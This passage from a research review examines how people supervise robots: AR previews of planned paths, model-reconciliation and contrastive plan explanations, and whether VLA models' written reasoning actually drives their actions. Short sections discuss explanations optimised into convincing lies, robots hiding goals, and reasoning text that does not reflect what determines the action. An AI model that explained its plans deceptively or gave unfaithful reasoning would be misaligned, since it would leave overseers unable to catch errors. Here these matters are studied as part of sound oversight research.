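- With no preview, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they thought it was about to hit something.

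| | Headset | Monitor | No preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average time per movement | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | not comparable |
| Workload rating (0–100, lower is easier) | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |

Rosen and colleagues summarise this as 16% higher accuracy and 62% less time than the next best system, the monitor. The gain in accuracy is 10 percentage points, or roughly 16% of the monitor's score. The figure for time is wrong, because the headset saved 7.4 s, or 38% of the time people needed with the monitor. The 62% is how much longer people took with the monitor than with the headset.

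The sensitivity score d′ is the standardised difference between the rate of correct alarms and the rate of false ones. It therefore corrects for people who answer "collision" every time, who catch every collision but also reject every safe movement. For someone equally prone to both kinds of error, a d′ of 1.79 would mean catching about 81% of collisions and rejecting 19% of safe movements, while a d′ of 0.94 would mean catching about 68% and rejecting 32%.

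The study's comparison between headset and monitor is sound, because people did the same task with both and the experimenters alternated the order. The comparison with no preview is weaker. That condition always came first, so people had already seen all 14 movements once when they put on the headset. The task without a preview was also different, because people had to stop a moving arm before it hit a block instead of studying a still picture for as long as they liked.

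People were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than with no preview. Many found the mouse controls cumbersome and confusing, and about a third said they liked being able to walk around the robot with the headset. So a display of the path also has to let people relate it to the objects in front of them.

Even with the headset, people misjudged about one movement in four and took 12 s to judge each one. The task was harder than seeing that a line ends at a wine glass, because the experimenters had arranged the blocks so that some hid others from any one viewpoint. A 2 s countdown would be far too short for judgements this hard. Waiting for the person's approval would give them enough time, but the robot would stand still for 12 s before each movement.

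### Handing over a cube and walking round a corner

A preview can also help people adjust to a robot without stopping it. In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) had 16 people hand an 8 cm cube to a robot arm. Through a headset, the participants saw a wireframe where the robot had located the cube and a translucent gripper in the pose it planned to use. If the robot has the cube's position wrong, the wireframe appears beside the cube, so the person can see the error directly.

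In half of the trials, the experimenters added an error averaging 10 cm to the estimated position and tilted the estimated orientation. The robot then reached for the wrong place, and the person had to move the cube into the gripper. Without the display, the robot failed to grasp the cube 10 times while completing 48 successful handovers, compared with four failures with the display. In trials without the added error, it failed four times with or without the display.

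People who could see the planned grasp tended to move the cube into position early and hold it still, while those who couldn't see it kept adjusting as the arm approached. The arm slowed considerably over the last 7 cm, which gave them time to adjust. Participants rated the robot as more predictable with the display (4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.59 without it) and trusted it more. But the 16 participants were all young people from one university, the cube had a tracking marker on every face, and the trials with added error always came after the ones without, so people had already had some practice.

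In the study by Gu and colleagues, a headset let people see a robot through a wall. Eighteen people fetched objects from either side of a T-junction where a wheeled robot was driving at up to 1 m/s. They wore headphones playing industrial noise so that they couldn't hear the robot coming. In the first round the headset showed nothing, in the second it showed a model of the robot at its current position, and in the third it added an arrow pointing to the robot's destination.

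| | Nothing shown | Robot shown | Robot and arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Collisions can happen at any time" (agreement, 1–7) | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Time to fetch an object | 24.6 s | 25.6 s | 25.1 s |
| Time spent within 1 m of the robot | 4.4 s | 5.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Time spent within 0.5 m of the robot | 0.6 s | 0.9 s | 1.4 s |

People felt safer but were no faster, and they spent more time within half a metre of the robot. Gu and colleagues suggest that knowing the robot's movements made people comfortable near it. The rounds always came in the same order, though, so growing used to the robot could also explain their comfort by the third round. The extra time near a moving robot is a benefit only if people's confidence was justified, which the study didn't measure. The robot also drove only in straight lines, so a single arrow could show its whole path.

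### Timing the stop

*Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) timed how quickly a preview led someone to interrupt a robot, which none of these earlier experiments did. The robot has two arms and a movable head with eyes drawn on a screen. Before it picks something up or puts it down, the head and eyes turn toward the object or the destination. In the Mirror Eyes version, each pupil also shows a small mirrored camera image of whatever the robot is looking at. If a person can't tell from the angle of the eyes which of two plates the robot means, they can see the plate in its pupils.

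Thirty-three people asked the robot to put a bottle or a can on a red or a white plate, and said "stop" if it was doing the wrong thing. They used the robot once with ordinary eyes and once with Mirror Eyes. With each type of eyes, it carried out one request correctly, picked up the wrong object for another, and took the right object to the wrong plate for a third. Nobody told the participants what the eyes were for.

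| Error | Ordinary eyes | Mirror Eyes | Difference | Earliest stop, ordinary / Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.52 s | 4.66 s | 0.86 s | 2.45 s / 2.38 s |
| Wrong plate | 15.76 s | 14.58 s | 1.18 s | 14.09 s / 4.29 s |

The times were measured from when the robot's software began the function that carries out the task until the person said "stop", so they are not reaction times. The 14.58 s for the wrong plate, for example, includes the whole pick-up, when nothing had gone wrong yet. The useful figures are the differences of about a second, and the effect of the display was statistically significant across both errors combined. At its speed, the kitchen arm would travel 43 cm in 0.86 s.

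The eyes could have given people far more warning, because the robot looked at the wrong plate well before its arm moved there. A few participants stopped it about 10 s earlier than anyone did when it had ordinary eyes. Krüger and colleagues observed that most people seemed to notice the wrong plate in the pupils but waited for the arm to confirm it. Waiting was reasonable, since a robot may look at a plate because it is about to use it or because it is scanning the table, and the image in the pupil is the same either way.

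Each session lasted only about 5 minutes, so participants might learn to trust the eyes with practice, as Krüger and colleagues expect. Most participants were students and researchers in engineering and the natural sciences. The reported results include how early people stopped mistaken actions but not how often they stopped correct ones. Earlier stopping is less useful if it comes with more false alarms.

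### Previews from learned policies

A learned policy that outputs actions in chunks has no complete path to draw, so Jiang and colleagues show the operator the current chunk as lines. Their policies output 30 actions at a time and the robot carries out 20 a second, so the preview reaches 1.5 s ahead. The policy computes a new chunk every 10 actions, and the display redraws the lines every half second while the robot keeps moving. If the lines lead somewhere wrong, the operator holds down a trigger on a hand controller and steers the arm. The policy keeps running meanwhile, and its lines show what the robot would do if the operator let go of the trigger.

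They tried this on a real arm with two kinds of policy, one of them a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and retrained the policies on the operator's corrections. In one task, the robot had to put a pot on a stove, put a carrot in it and close the lid. The operator took over when the lines showing the planned path missed the carrot, or went to the pot before the gripper had picked up the carrot.

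The reported gains are large. Across the tasks, retraining with their method gave average success rates of 70.3% for one policy and 76.9% for the VLA, compared with 44.0% and 57.8% for a standard method whose operators had no preview. But the two methods also learn from corrections in different ways. The standard method only imitates what the operator did, while the new one also trains the policy to avoid the chunk that the operator rejected. Jiang and colleagues separated the two factors for the policy that isn't a VLA:

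| Success rate after retraining | Imitation, no preview | Imitation, preview | Avoiding rejected chunks, no preview | Avoiding rejected chunks, preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 40% | 36% | 68% |
| Cooking the carrot | 24% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 16% | 40% |

When the policy learned by imitation alone, corrections made with a preview gave no consistent advantage. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so the four-point difference for the carrot is a single attempt. The preview helped when the policy also learned from the rejected chunks.

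These numbers all describe the robot after retraining, so they don't show what share of the errors the operators spotted in the lines, or how often they took over unnecessarily. There is some indirect evidence that the operators acted early. Policies trained on previewed corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing off to retry when nothing had gone wrong. If the operators had stepped in only after errors, their corrections would have contained many recovery movements.

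This preview would let the kitchen owner save the glass if they were already watching the arm. The arm takes 1.6 s to reach the glass, and the first chunk would cover 75 of the 80 cm, so the lines would point almost to the glass as soon as the arm started. The owner needs 1.1 s to judge, press and wait for the arm to stop, which leaves half a second to spare. With the straight reach and no preview, the same owner couldn't tell the goal until 0.33 s before contact, too late to stop the arm. Even with the preview, an owner who first needs 0.7 s to notice the lines would be 0.2 s too late, because the robot doesn't wait before it starts.

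The robot may also never follow much of the displayed path, because policies normally discard the end of each chunk when they replan, as *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) explains. In Jiang and colleagues' set-up, the robot follows a third of each displayed path before the next chunk replaces it. The owner could stop the arm because of a bad ending that the policy was about to drop, or relax because of a good ending that disappears half a second later. Their display doesn't distinguish the part the robot will follow from the part it will discard. It draws later actions in darker colours, which makes the least certain part of the path stand out most.

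A preview can already be out of date when it appears, because the scene may change while the policy is computing, as *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) points out. If someone moves the glass during that time, the lines still show correctly where the arm will go, but they may now run through the glass instead of past it. Conventional planners can have a similar problem. In the handover study, the display froze once the person told the robot to begin, and the arm went to the frozen position even if the cube was no longer there.

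### What a drawn path gets wrong

The path can also appear in the wrong place. Suppose the marker on the owner's table is 2 m from the glass and the headset's estimate of the marker's orientation is off by 2°. The end of the drawn path then shifts by 7 cm, enough to move it from the glass to the cup beside it. If the owner wanted the cup, they would see a plan that looks correct and approve it, even though the robot would reach for the glass.

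Small misalignments are common. One participant in the handover study found the offset between the wireframe and the real cube distracting, even in a trial without added error. A wireframe beside the cube can mean either that the robot has misjudged the cube's position and will miss it, or just that the headset has drawn a correct estimate in the wrong place.

With a moving robot, the headset's error about its own position adds to the robot's, as happened in the T-junction study. The headset in that study received the robot's position only 10 times a second, and a robot at full speed travels 10 cm between updates. Many times, the headset lost track of its location, and the wearer had to walk back to the marker and say "calibrate". Its display also covered only part of the wearer's field of view, so people kept turning their heads to look for the robot. The HoloLens that Rosen and colleagues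 used drew virtual objects in front of real ones even when they should have been behind them, which removes one of the main cues for judging whether an arm will hit a block or pass behind it.

Drawing more of the plan doesn't necessarily help, because the drawing covers up the scene. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *EVE*, built a phone and tablet app that places a life-size virtual arm in the user's surroundings, to collect training data rather than for oversight. The arm hid so much of the view that they let users replace it with a cylinder where the hand would be, green for an open gripper and red for a closed one. At the T-junction, one person who saw the robot and its arrow warned that any more features would "introduce clutter". A possible remedy is to show each item only when it matters. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a system that learns from experts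 when to show or hide a robot's path, position and destination.

Even a perfectly aligned, up-to-date path shows only where the arm will go, not what will happen when the gripper touches something. The owner can see the fingers close around the cup, but not whether the cup will slip, tip over or crack. In the handover study, the gripper failed to grasp the cube four times in each condition with the display, although everyone could see the planned grasp. The path also doesn't show force, so a light touch and a hard push can look the same. Video from a world model, a neural network that predicts future images, can show the results of contact, but the prediction may be wrong.

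A path also leaves out the robot's reasons. If the line makes a wide detour around a part of the table that looks empty, the owner can't tell whether the robot has seen something the owner missed or is avoiding an object that isn't there.

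## How can a robot explain why it chose a plan?

Researchers in explainable planning try to give people the reasons for a robot's plan, which a drawing of its path doesn't show. For example, an owner who learns that the robot's arm is taking a detour to avoid a puddle doesn't need to stop the arm.

A planner can easily explain its choice by listing the rules and costs it used. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) warns that such an explanation may be useless to a non-expert, whose model of the task differs from the robot's. The explanation has to address whichever of the person's beliefs makes the plan look wrong.

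### Two models of one task

A planner works from a model of the task, which contains the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions, with each action's requirements, effects and cost. It searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. The person watching judges the plan by their own mental model, which is their set of beliefs about the same things.

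Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call the robot's model $M^R$ and the person's model $M^H$. They write $C(\pi, M)$ for the cost of a plan π according to a model *M*, and $C^*_M$ for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan is the cheapest in $M^R$, but it looks wrong to the person whenever

$$C(\pi, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}$$

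One example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To someone who doesn't know this, tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step.

If a robot's plan doesn't match what a person expects, the robot can switch to an explicable plan, which fits the person's expectations, even if it is less efficient. Or it can keep its original plan and explain it by correcting the person's beliefs that make it look wrong, which is called model reconciliation.

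### Finding the smallest correction

Suppose a rescue robot has to reach a room in a damaged building. The route through a corridor would use 5 units of battery charge, but rubble blocks it, so the robot takes a detour that uses 9. Its supervisor has only the old floor plan and thinks the corridor is open. The supervisor also believes the battery holds 20 units of charge, when it holds 12.

The robot could correct both beliefs, but Chakraborti and colleagues look for the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's model. The search starts from the person's model and changes one belief at a time to match the robot's model. After each change, it recomputes the optimal plan and compares it with the robot's plan.

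| Beliefs corrected | Cheapest route in the supervisor's model | Cost of the robot's route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor, 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Battery | Corridor, 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Corridor | Detour, 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Both | Detour, 9 | 9 | 0 |

The robot can explain the detour by telling the supervisor only that the corridor is blocked. Correcting the supervisor's belief about the battery alone would not explain the detour, because 12 units would cover either route. Once the supervisor knows about the corridor, the battery level adds nothing to the explanation. If the supervisor had thought the battery held only 8 units, the detour would have looked impossible, and the robot would have had to correct both beliefs.

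In the Fetch example, the two models differ in three places, but the robot only needs to correct one of them to justify its plan. It can explain that driving requires a tucked arm without mentioning its torso.

The smallest explanation helps the person understand only the plan it explains. After the detour, the rescue robot will have 3 units of charge left while the supervisor believes it has 11, so the supervisor may order a second trip that the robot can't finish. An explanation of one plan can also undermine the explanation of another. Suppose the supervisor later learns that a wall has collapsed and opened a shortcut of cost 6, but not that the shortcut ends in stairs the robot can't climb. The detour then looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever other differences the person later learns about.

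### Changing the plan or explaining it

An explicable plan needs no explanation, but it can be expensive or impossible. It also leaves the person's false beliefs in place. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner weigh the two remedies against each other by minimising

$$|E| + \alpha \left( C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R} \right)$$

Here |*E*| is the number of corrections, and the bracketed term is the extra cost of the chosen plan over the robot's lowest-cost plan. The constant α sets how many corrections the robot will give to save one unit of cost. The robot must be able to carry out the chosen plan, and the plan must be optimal in the person's model after the corrections.

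They demonstrated this with a Fetch robot in a mock search after a disaster. The commander expected the robot to take a route that was now blocked. With a high α, the robot took the route that required the least work, through a newly opened passage, and gave three corrections to justify it. With a low α, it cleared rubble from another passage, which was more work but needed only one correction. Even the most explicable plan needed some explanation, because the expected route was blocked.

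The maps in their user experiment show how steep the trade-off can be:

| Plan | Average corrections | Average cost to the robot | Best choice when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest | 2.5 | 5.5 | above 0.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | between 0.13 and 0.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | below 0.13 |

The thresholds in the last column were calculated by putting the averages into the formula. They are only illustrative, because the averages come from different sets of maps. On these maps, avoiding explanation altogether nearly tripled the robot's cost.

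The search can be slow because the robot may have to solve a new planning problem for every set of corrections it considers, and ten differences allow 1,024 sets. On two standard planning problems, involving a Mars rover and a robot bartender, the search took between 1 and 45 s when the models differed in two places, and between 53 s and 93 minutes when they differed in ten. A later survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), reports that newer methods make this kind of planning no harder in principle than ordinary planning. The person still needs time to take in the explanation, so explanations are better suited to approving a plan before the robot acts than to stopping it during a two-second reach.

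### Asking "why this rather than that?"

People usually want to know why a robot chose its plan over one particular alternative, not over every possible one. For example, a supervisor may want to know why the robot is taking a detour rather than the corridor. This is a contrastive question, and the alternative the person has in mind is called the foil.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) sorts such questions into seven forms, such as why the robot takes one action rather than another in a given situation, or why it does one thing before another rather than after it. The planner turns the question into a constraint, plans again under that constraint, and compares the new plan with the original. Suppose the rescue robot could clear the rubble at a cost of 8. A plan that has to use the corridor would then cost 13, and the robot can answer that the corridor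 would cost 4 more than the detour because of the rubble.

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) points out that the new plan may also differ in ways unrelated to the question. If it visits two other rooms in the opposite order, the supervisor might mistake that difference for the reason behind the robot's choice.

If the robot can't clear the rubble, no plan satisfies the constraint. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) explains such failures by naming a necessary intermediate step that the robot can't achieve, such as reaching the far end of the corridor. In the study, 37 of 39 people preferred a concise explanation to a list of three failed plans, but this doesn't show which explanation they understood better.

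A contrastive question also tells the robot something about the person. A supervisor who asks "why not the corridor?" probably thinks it is open.

### Can people use the corrections?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) were the first to test model reconciliation with people, in two experiments based on the search of a damaged building. Their paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, is a follow-up to the original paper and has the same main title.

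In the first study, people explained plans themselves. Each participant saw 12 plans, each drawn on the true map next to a teammate's outdated map, and marked corrections on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. The 12 people who received no further instructions mostly marked every difference. Another 10, whom the researchers asked to give as little information as possible, mostly produced the same minimal corrections as the algorithm. Many participants in the first group felt that corrections alone weren't enough and added notes in their own words. Some people compared the plan's cost with that of an alternative, which is a contrastive explanation.

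In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with the robot's route drawn on them, and knew the maps might be out of date. They had to decide whether each route was the best one or merely one that would work. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to the map, or pass. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan.

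People who asked for an explanation usually gave the right answer, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. They asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable, though still about a third of the time. (The paper bases its figures for these requests on 447 plans, but 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324.)

The experiment shows that people can read corrections to a map and draw the right conclusion from them. It doesn't show that they can catch a bad plan, because every correction was true and no plan was impossible, despite the warning that some might be. When the explanation was complete, the right answer was always "best", so someone who just trusted the robot would have scored well. On a few maps, the explanation showed only that the route would work, and people generally recognised this too, which is better evidence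 of understanding.

### Does an explanation improve the decision?

A test that more closely resembles approving or rejecting a plan has to include plans that the person should reject. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, ran such a test with delivery routes for a mobile robot that had to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. Each participant received a price for each of these, such as $1 for every second of travel, and had to say whether the proposed route was the best one at those prices. Half of the routes were the best, and the robot had planned the other half with different priorities.

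All participants saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw one to three alternatives, with what each would gain and lose and why the robot had rejected it. For example, the robot might reject a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If time is worth $1 a second, the 5 minutes are worth $300, so rejecting the route makes sense only if a collision costs more than $750. Someone who puts the cost of a collision at $500 can see that the robot has chosen wrongly.

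Of 106 people recruited online, 99 gave valid answers, each for three routes. The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper also describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which is a different and much larger effect. For a typical participant and route, the fitted model implies these chances of a correct answer:

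| | Robot's route was the best | A better route existed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68% | 44% |
| Contrastive explanation | 89% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people accepted more than half of the routes they should have rejected, and were as confident about these as about the good ones. The explanation helped because it showed people the robot's priorities and gave them a specific alternative to compare, even though it was worded as a defence of the robot's choice. With it, people still accepted about one bad route in four. The conditions were favourable, since the estimates were accurate and people knew exactly what they wanted. An owner who has to weigh a quick reach against a small risk to a wine glass has no set values for comparing the two.

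*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also asked people to accept or reject plans. Thirty participants judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. With plans from a language model, half of which were wrong, they judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 correctly without an explanation and 1.76 with one. But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct before the person decided. The improvement shows that people mostly believe an accurate verdict, but a robot can't give one if it doesn't know its plan is wrong.

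### Explaining one step at a time

A long explanation before the robot starts can be hard to remember by the time it matters. The rescue robot could mention the blocked corridor when it turns off the expected route, and the battery only when it heads for a charger.

*Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of timing the corrections. The first explains enough at each stage to justify everything the robot has done so far. The second justifies only the next action. The third allows for several equally good plans and explains only when the robot's actions no longer fit any of them.

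They tested these on people supervising a simulated Mars rover, who had to say whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. The researchers had planted two random actions. They had also left facts out of the instructions, such as the rover's limited storage and the need to calibrate its camera, so some correct actions looked strange. Participants also had spatial puzzles to solve, which kept them busy. Thirty people took part in each condition.

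| When the robot explained | Accuracy | Actions questioned | People excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 0.80 | 7.3 | 11 |
| In parts, at arbitrary times | 0.75 | 8.8 | 11 |
| Enough to justify all actions so far | 0.86 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Enough to justify the next action | 0.85 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Only when no equally cheap plan fits | 0.87 | 4.9 | 12 |

Well-timed explanations led to fewer needless objections, and people generally reported a lower workload. Splitting the explanation at arbitrary times made things worse, so the benefit came from matching each part to the action it explained.

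The last column is more worrying for someone with a stop button. Zakershahrak and colleagues excluded 56 of the 150 participants for failing to identify the two planted actions. Some may have been careless online workers, but missing a wrong action is also how supervision fails. The exclusions were about equally common in all five conditions, so nothing suggests that better timing helped people catch real errors. The accuracy figures mostly reflect false alarms, and someone who questioned no actions would have scored 0.93.

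### When the robot misjudges the person

Model reconciliation needs a copy of the person's mental model, and the 2017 paper on it assumes that the robot has one in the same format as its own model. In practice, the robot has to estimate the person's model. If the rescue robot wrongly assumes that the supervisor already knows about the rubble, it will find nothing to correct and will take the detour without explaining why.

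Chakraborti and colleagues' 2020 survey describes several ways for a robot to explain its plan when it doesn't know what the person believes. The robot can prepare one explanation that works for several possible mental models, or infer the person's beliefs from the alternative plan they ask about. It can also learn directly from people which pieces of information make an action seem reasonable, without representing their beliefs. The survey points out that this last approach may produce explanations that people find satisfying but that aren't true.

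The theory also assumes that people with correct beliefs can work out the best plan. This is easy with two routes, but with a dozen rooms and several tasks, a person may know every relevant fact and still not see why the plan is best. That probably explains some of the times participants asked for an explanation of a plan that was already optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests partly to the difficulty of planning and partly to the penalties in the game. When the planning is hard, the robot has to help with the calculation, for example by comparing the plan with one alternative or by leaving out details that don't affect the choice.

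### When the robot is the one that is wrong

Suppose the corridor is open, but the rescue robot has misclassified a shadow in its camera image as rubble. The algorithm produces the same explanation as before, "the corridor is blocked". If the supervisor believes it, the detour becomes optimal in the supervisor's model too, and the supervisor has no reason left to object. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could dispute the explanation, but their search only changes the person's model to bring it closer to the robot's.

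An explanation at least gives the supervisor a claim to check. If the robot reports that "the corridor is blocked", the supervisor can check the camera image, whereas with only a route drawn on a map, they wouldn't know where to look. People may still not check, especially given automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

The features that make an explanation convincing don't always make it accurate. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), people placed more trust in explanations that covered more of a robot's route, even when they knew that the extra parts didn't matter. *Let people fail!* (2024) cites earlier findings that explanations built on what a person and a robot both know can influence people more than accurate ones. A designer can exploit this. A method that searches for the smallest correction to a person's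 understanding that makes a plan look optimal will find the smallest lie that does so if the correction no longer has to be true. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) devotes a chapter to such deception and to behaviour that hides a robot's goal.

A partial remedy is to let corrections run both ways. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask why the arm can't grasp the "greenish cup". A language model matches the phrase to an object the robot knows as a green mug, then checks the robot's records in a fixed order:

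- whether the robot knows this kind of object
- whether it can in fact do what the user asked
- whether it has located the object in the scene
- whether some condition for the action is missing, or the robot was never trained to do it

The robot reports the first mismatch it finds, so it doesn't need a full copy of the user's mental model. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer that it is closed, and the software changes the robot's record. If the robot has missed an object, the software may suggest moving the wheelchair to give the camera a better view, or it may add the object to the robot's records. The user can correct facts about the current scene, but new objects and skills often need an expert. A mistaken user can also put a false fact into the robot's model.

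### Explanations in a language model's words

In Besch and colleagues' system, the language model searches records that the robot also uses to decide which actions are possible. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use several language-model agents to answer people's questions about a planner's output, including questions about conflicting goals. They compared this system in a user study with an interface that fills in fixed sentence templates. A language model can handle an owner's own wording and follow-up questions, while templates can answer only the questions their designer foresaw.

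The wording can also hide a weak plan. In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues let people pick a step from which the language model would rewrite its plan. Trust afterwards averaged 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the plain language-model planner, but people correctly judged an average of only 1.38 of the 2 plans, compared with 1.52. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been fixed and check it less carefully. They also warn that developers tune language models on people's ratings, which favours convincing answers over correct ones.

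With a conventional planner, a developer can check the language model's explanation against the facts and costs that produced the plan. A vision-language-action model has no such list of facts and costs, so the developer can't do the same with the reasoning text that some of these models write.

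## Do learned robot policies do what their stated plans say?

A conventional planner stores a blocked corridor as an entry in a model, and a person can delete the entry and see the route change. A VLA computes its actions with billions of numerical weights, and no single weight has to represent a goal, a step or an obstacle. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) says the mechanisms inside these models are largely a black box and that few researchers have studied them. A VLA that puts a cup in the sink may contain nothing like the task plan "pick up cup, move to sink". It may only have learned how people moved the arm in similar scenes during the demonstrations.

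*A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that the camera image can dominate a VLA's actions, and that even the instruction often has no effect when the scene alone is enough to determine the task. If every demonstration at the kitchen table involved the cup, the arm might reach for the cup even when the owner asks for the glass.

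Some VLAs write out a plan before they act. The owner can rely on that text only if it describes the scene correctly, influences the action, and matches what the action achieves.

### Writing before moving

Zawalski and colleagues introduced embodied chain of thought in 2024. They adapted a practice from language models, which often answer better after writing out intermediate steps, and trained a robot policy to write its reasoning before each action. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, describe the usual order. In the kitchen, the text might contain:

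- the task in other words ("put the plastic cup in the sink")
- a plan for the whole task ("grasp the cup, carry it to the sink, let go")
- the current subtask ("grasp the cup")
- the next movement ("move forward and right")
- the positions of the visible objects

The action follows. In the original design it is a single small movement, and in many newer policies it is an action chunk. The model produces the text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write this as

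$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi(z_k \mid z_{<k}, o)$$

where *o* is what the policy receives, $z_1$ to $z_K$ are the pieces of reasoning, and *a* is the action. In the term for the action, *o* appears next to *z*. The policy can therefore compute its action from the text, from the image, or from a mixture of the two. Putting the text before the action allows it to matter but doesn't force it to.

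The source of the training text is another reason for doubt. Duan and colleagues had a language model write the reasoning for existing successful demonstrations. The policy therefore learns to produce a plausible account of somebody else's movements, and this training does not reward it for correctly reporting its own computation.

Writing the plan also takes time. On a desktop graphics card, the original method averaged 5.0 s per step, while the kitchen arm reaches the glass in 1.6 s. Duan and colleagues noticed that only 8.4% of the plan's wording changed from one step to the next. They reused the old text where possible, generated the parts in parallel, and let the robot act while the text updated in the background. This cut the time per step to 0.69 s, and average success in simulation rose from 70.3% to 77.5%. However, the text a supervisor sees may describe an older camera image than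 the one the robot is acting on.

### Three ways the text can mislead

| Failure | In the kitchen | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The text misreads the scene | The text places the cup where the glass stands, and the arm goes there | Compare the text with the table |
| The text doesn't drive the action | The text correctly locates the cup, but the image alone sends the arm to the glass | Change the text and see whether the action changes |
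| The action doesn't achieve what the text describes | The arm aims for the cup but closes its fingers on the glass | Predict or watch the outcome |

The middle row concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a policy's stated reasoning reflects what determines its action. Foutter and colleagues separate faithfulness from usefulness, because training a policy to write out its reasoning may improve its actions even if the text doesn't reflect how it chooses them. An owner who sees correct text and a wrong movement can't tell whether the text had no influence or the arm carried out the plan badly. A developer needs to know which happened, because better motor control won't help if the text has no effect.

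### Does the text drive the action?

Duan and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short. They made the model output an action after only the first *i* pieces of text, and measured how far this action $A_i$ was from the action *A* that followed the complete text:

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences across all the action's components. A large value suggests that the missing text mattered. When the model wrote no reasoning at all, the value was notably low, so its actions stayed close to those it took after the full text. Duan and colleagues think this is because they built on OpenVLA, an earlier model that had learned to act without reasoning.

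If removing the text barely changes the action, the text may have little influence on the action, but this doesn't prove that it is irrelevant. When the image makes both the right text and the right action obvious, removing the text changes nothing, even in a policy that would have followed different text. A large change is also ambiguous, because the policy always saw complete reasoning in this training and may act differently simply because the input looks unfamiliar.

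The distance also doesn't reflect consequences. In the earlier example, the glass is at (1, 4) and the cup is at (−1, 4). A first step of 1 cm is (0.24, 0.97) toward the glass and (−0.24, 0.97) toward the cup, so the two steps are 0.49 cm apart. A step toward the glass that is 49% shorter also differs from the full step by 0.49 cm, so the arm gets the same score for slowing down as for changing its target.

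Replacing the text with wrong text is a more direct test. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short paragraph before every chunk of ten actions. They used ten simulated tasks that all start from the same tabletop scene, so only language determines the goal. In some runs they changed the object names in the instruction, the reasoning, or both, and they counted how often the robot completed the original task. Each row below covers 600 attempts.

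| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot received the same wrong instruction and started from the same positions. Correct reasoning text raised success by 47.8 percentage points and helped in all ten tasks, so it clearly influenced this policy's actions. But success was still 38 points below normal, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The instruction probably also affects the action directly, although its conflict with the reasoning text may account for some of the gap.

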